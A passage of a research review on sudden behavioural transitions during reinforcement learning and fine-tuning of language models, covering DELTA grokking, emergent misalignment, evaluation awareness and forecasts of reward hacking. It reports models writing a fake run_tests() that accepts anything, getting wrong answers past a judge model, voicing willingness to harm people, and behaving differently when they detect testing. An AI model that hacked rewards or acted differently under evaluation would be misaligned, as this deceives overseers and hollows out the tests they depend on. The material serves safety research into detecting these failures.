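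| Local learning coefficient | No | 6.9 billion | None | High | Retrospective |
| Losses on single tokens | Yes, for rare skills | 1.5 billion | None | Very low | Retrospective |
| Induction-head formula | Yes | 6.9 billion | Forecast possible before the run | Low, using small trial runs | Held-out |
| Fine-tuning forecasts | Yes | 13 billion; 70 billion for the open forecast | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | Many fine-tuning runs | Held-out; one prospective forecast, unverified |
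| Memorization forecasts | Yes | 12 billion | About half of cases found with 12 to 16% of the compute | High for good recall | Held-out, mostly negative |

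## Do transitions become visible again in reinforcement learning and fine-tuning?

Individual transitions can become visible again when a developer trains a language model on one narrow kind of task. The clearest cases come from reinforcement learning on hard programming puzzles, where a small model's success rate stays near zero for hundreds of steps and then climbs to almost 100%. The evidence for sudden changes in fine-tuning is mixed, and frontier developers have published little about what happens during such runs.

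If many abrupt changes add up to one smooth loss curve, narrow training should make the individual changes visible. When a data set trains only five equally useful skills, learning one of them removes a fifth of the excess loss. Each skill also comes up more often, so it takes fewer steps to learn. In Nam and colleagues' solvable model, a skill that takes 320,000 steps to climb from 10% to 90% in a mixed run takes 320 steps if it is a thousand times more common.

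### Puzzles the model could not solve

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a collection of artificial programming problems sorted into families. Some families come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured tape. Sun and colleagues rewrote the game as a new programming language, so no model could have seen solutions in its training data. In the family they studied most closely, a program must recognize tapes that contain a given colour sequence.

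They used a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. It solved none of these puzzles even with 128 attempts at each. They then trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes a group of attempts at each problem and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

The algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training that rewarded only complete solutions therefore made no progress.

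Sun and colleagues got past this in two stages. They first rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed. Progress under this reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with less than 1% of programs passing every test. They then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

They call this grokking, but it differs from the original arithmetic result, in which the network had already fitted its training examples during the plateau. This model was still failing on its training problems, so there was no gap between training and test performance to close.

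The scoring rule may account for part of the jump, because a program earned the reward only if it passed every test. Plotting the share of tests passed throughout the second stage would show how much the model improved before the jump.

Some problem families never reached a jump, so a flat reward curve is not always followed by one. On a harder Manufactoria family, the share of tests passed rose slightly and levelled off, while the rate of complete solutions stayed at zero. The outcome also depended on what the model practised first. Practice on a related pattern-matching family led to near-complete mastery of the original puzzles, but practice on an equally difficult family about comparing numbers did not.

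### Plateaus from sparse reward

A plateau followed by a jump does not require any reorganization inside the model, because rare success is enough to produce one. Sun and colleagues used 48 problems per step and 16 attempts at each. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability, the number of groups that contain a success is easy to calculate:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups with at least one success | Such groups per training step |
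|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.016% | one every 130 steps |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | one every 13 steps |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 15% | 7 |
| 10% | 81% | 39 |

Each success makes further successes more likely, so learning speeds up. In a minimal model, a single adjustable number, the log-odds of success, determines the success rate p. If we leave out the division by the standard deviation, p grows on average as

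growth rate of p = η × p² × (1 − p)²,

where η is a learning rate. Going from 0.1 to 10% then takes about 38 times as long as going from 10 to 90%. With the division and groups of 16, it still takes roughly 20 times as long. This model has no circuit to assemble, but its reward curve has a long plateau and a sharp rise.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a similar explanation for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. It derives both the plateau and the later transition from the training dynamics, and argues that sparse rewards become useful when the data keep the model working near the limit of its current ability. The DELTA results fit this account, but they also fit the explanation that a new internal mechanism forms during the plateau. Researchers would have to examine the model's internals at checkpoints before the jump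 to distinguish the two explanations.

The minimal model also suggests a warning signal for the jump. While the success rate p is small, 1/p falls in a straight line, so p has only doubled halfway through the wait. An ordinary plot would not show this doubling, but at 768 attempts per step, a success rate of 0.1% gives about 77 successes in 100 steps, which is enough to notice it. Researchers could check on existing training logs whether extending the line predicts the jump.

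Failed attempts may also indicate which problems a model will later solve. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) measures entropy, which is high when a model is unsure of the next token. When the model failed on problems that it later solved, its uncertainty was concentrated near the start of the answer. Failures on problems that it kept failing did not show this pattern. Recording entropy takes little extra work, but the comparison is retrospective because it sorts problems by whether the model later solved them.

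### Was the ability already there?

Reinforcement learning might only bring out an ability that the model acquired in pretraining. Sun and colleagues argue against this for DELTA because the original model never succeeded in 128 attempts. But even if they made 128 attempts on each of the 100 test puzzles, or 12,800 in total, a model with a 0.01% success rate would still have about a 28% chance of failing every one. The result shows that the ability was very rare at best, but the model may still have had parts of it.

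Experiments with random rewards show that elicitation does happen elsewhere. A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must come from something the model already has. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses striking gains by Qwen's mathematics models on a standard test after training with random rewards. One proposed explanation is that the models had seen the test problems in pretraining and that further training reinforced memorized solutions.

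*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to test what a model has learned by different points in pretraining. In OLMo-2, correct rewards became effective at a stage when random rewards did not yet bring comparable gains. Every run from one early checkpoint ended with a score of zero, but eight runs from a later checkpoint varied widely, with final scores between 1 and 26. A single failed reinforcement learning run is therefore weak evidence that a checkpoint lacks an ability.

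A jump that only brings out an existing ability still changes what users can do with the model. But whether the ability already existed matters for forecasting, because a developer may be able to reveal an existing ability earlier by fine-tuning a copy of the model.

### Misbehaviour from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then expressed a willingness to harm people when answering unrelated questions. This effect, called emergent misalignment, seems like a natural place to look for a transition because the training data are narrow and the change in behaviour is large.

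Turner and colleagues (2025) reported a sharp internal transition in a simplified version of the experiment. They changed the model only through a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which alters a weight matrix along a single direction. To detect a turn in training, they compared the adapter's movement before and after each step t:

turn(t) = cosine similarity of [v(t + 5) − v(t)] and [v(t − 5) − v(t)],

where v is the adapter's vector. Movement in a straight line gives −1 and a complete reversal gives +1. Independent random movements give about 0, so a rise from −1 can also mean that noise has taken over from steady movement.

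*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and risky financial advice. The researchers alternated between training on risky and safe advice to see whether the transition would recur. The turning measure spiked at around step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not match the rise in misaligned answers and did not return when they trained on risky advice again. Instead, the measure oscillated whether the model was getting better or worse.

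This weakens the case for a general internal signature, though the published comparison is flawed because it uses the spike from the rank-1 adapter and a misalignment curve from a different experiment with larger adapters. The first spike could still have coincided with a change in the rank-1 model's own behaviour, but its failure to recur is harder to explain.

The behavioural measure has a threshold built in. Rao and colleagues asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another model rate the answers from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. A gradual fall in the ratings could therefore produce a sudden rise in the misalignment rate. Their early results were also misleading because the safe training answers were much longer than the risky ones. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples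 and then to resist further corruption. Once they made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again when training returned to risky advice.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, provide evidence from much larger models. They fine-tuned 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, and on secure code for comparison. Only two became consistently misaligned with both random seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. For each affected run, they looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure version was not significantly worse than the secure one:

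| Model | Last safe step, out of 40 | Coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |

In the plotted DeepSeek run, alignment was flat up to step 8 and then fell sharply. This drop is harder to attribute to the scoring rule, because the researchers averaged ratings from 0 to 10 instead of counting answers below a cut-off. But with a checkpoint only every four or five steps, a change that took a tenth of the run would look like a jump. The last safe step also depends on how many answers the researchers collected, since a larger test would detect a small decline earlier. For Qwen3-235B, that step differed by a factor of two between seeds.

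The evidence is stronger for the delay than for the jump. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an analysis by Arnold and Lörch (2025) that divides the change in behaviour into phases. Changes in alignment made up only about 3% of the total, and alignment declined last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A developer watching for any change in behaviour might therefore get an early sign of the decline, though most changes in style are harmless.

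The outcome of fine-tuning may be partly predictable before it starts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning predicted its alignment scores on them afterwards. This fits the idea that fine-tuning builds on tendencies already in the model. The activity helps predict which answers will change, but not when they will change.

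### Evaluation awareness

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognizes that it is being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model too often voiced suspicions that it was being tested.

The best-known figures from a frontier developer come from an experimental OpenAI run. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during that run. Two values are not enough to tell whether the rise was sudden. A steady rise in log-odds would have put the rate at about 7% halfway through, but a jump at any point would also fit both values. No measurements from intermediate checkpoints seem to be public.

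*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* offers slightly more detail by following an open model, Olmo 3, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and preference training to the version that reasons before answering. Comparing these stages can show which one increases evaluation awareness, but not how abruptly it rises within a stage. All six models in the study distinguished evaluation from ordinary use at some layers, so a rise in spoken awareness may partly mean that a model has become more likely to mention a distinction it already made.

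### Predicting reward hacking

Reward hacking can also spread quickly once a model finds a loophole, and here researchers have tried to predict the change. In *When RLHF Fails* (2026), Abahana and colleagues study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a learned reward model stands in for human ratings. They sort the changes between successive checkpoints into four classes: reward hacking, collapse (both the reward and an outside measure of quality fall), a reward model that tracks quality poorly, and disagreement between evaluators.

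According to Barez and colleagues, their predictor uses measurements that a developer can record during training, including the reward model's uncertainty, how far the model has drifted from its starting point and how varied its answers are. If the predictor's scores for harmless and harmful cases followed bell curves of equal width, a ROC-AUC of 0.82 would mean that a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless cases would catch about half of the harmful ones. That could help a team decide which checkpoints to inspect, but it would miss too many harmful cases to serve as the only safeguard.

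In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict reward hacking before the run begins. They trained Qwen3 models on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. In one version, the prompt says that run_tests() will check the solution but does not show the function, so the model can write its own run_tests() that accepts anything. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploit the loophole.

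Their simulator does not model the network's weights. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other outcome. At every simulated step it draws some attempts and updates the log-odds of each outcome. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

new shift = old shift + step size × (A × old shift + b),

where the shift is the change in log-odds since the start, A strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and b adds new ones. Both depend on the latest attempts, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacks on others more likely.

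Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the median onset of hacking under eight training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its typical error was 11.3%. Forecasting from five real runs of the same recipe gave an error of 23.5%, which shows how much the timing varies by chance. A higher initial hacking rate did not always mean an earlier onset, so the minimal model of sparse reward leaves out something important, such as competition from correct solutions.

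They also used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the training problems, then ran them. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings. The predictions came before the runs, but the test used small models, a known loophole and a detector built for it. The simulator also needs earlier runs on the same pool of problems, so it could not have predicted a kind of hack that never appeared in those runs.

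A team may misread the change if it has no outside measure of quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the judgments of another model. Late in training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the trained model had learned to get wrong answers approved by the judge. Adding known correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

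### Training on many tasks at once

Frontier reinforcement learning combines many kinds of task, which could blur transitions again. If a run contains 1,000 unrelated task families of equal size, mastering one raises the average success rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Mixing can also delay a transition, because the model attempts each family less often. In Sun and colleagues' set-up, a model with a 0.01% success rate on one family would succeed about once every 13 steps if it trained on that family alone, but about once every 1,300 steps if the family made up 1% of the problems.

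But mixing tasks does not always smooth the curve. In another DELTA experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on six families of bouncing-ball simulations together. Success on the whole mixture stayed near zero and then jumped to about 70% around step 200. If the model had learned the families at separate times, success would have risen in smaller steps. It probably learned them together because all six depend on the same skill, writing code that handles collisions correctly.

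Developers can also undo much of the blurring by plotting each task family separately. Sun and colleagues recommend tracking the hardest problems on their own because averaging them with easier ones hides them. This is simpler than in pretraining because every attempt has a score and a known task. Some large projects also train on narrower sets of tasks, as the K2 Team did with its five specialists. But evaluation awareness and broad misalignment are side effects with no task or reward of their own, so a developer has to test for them separately at each checkpoint.
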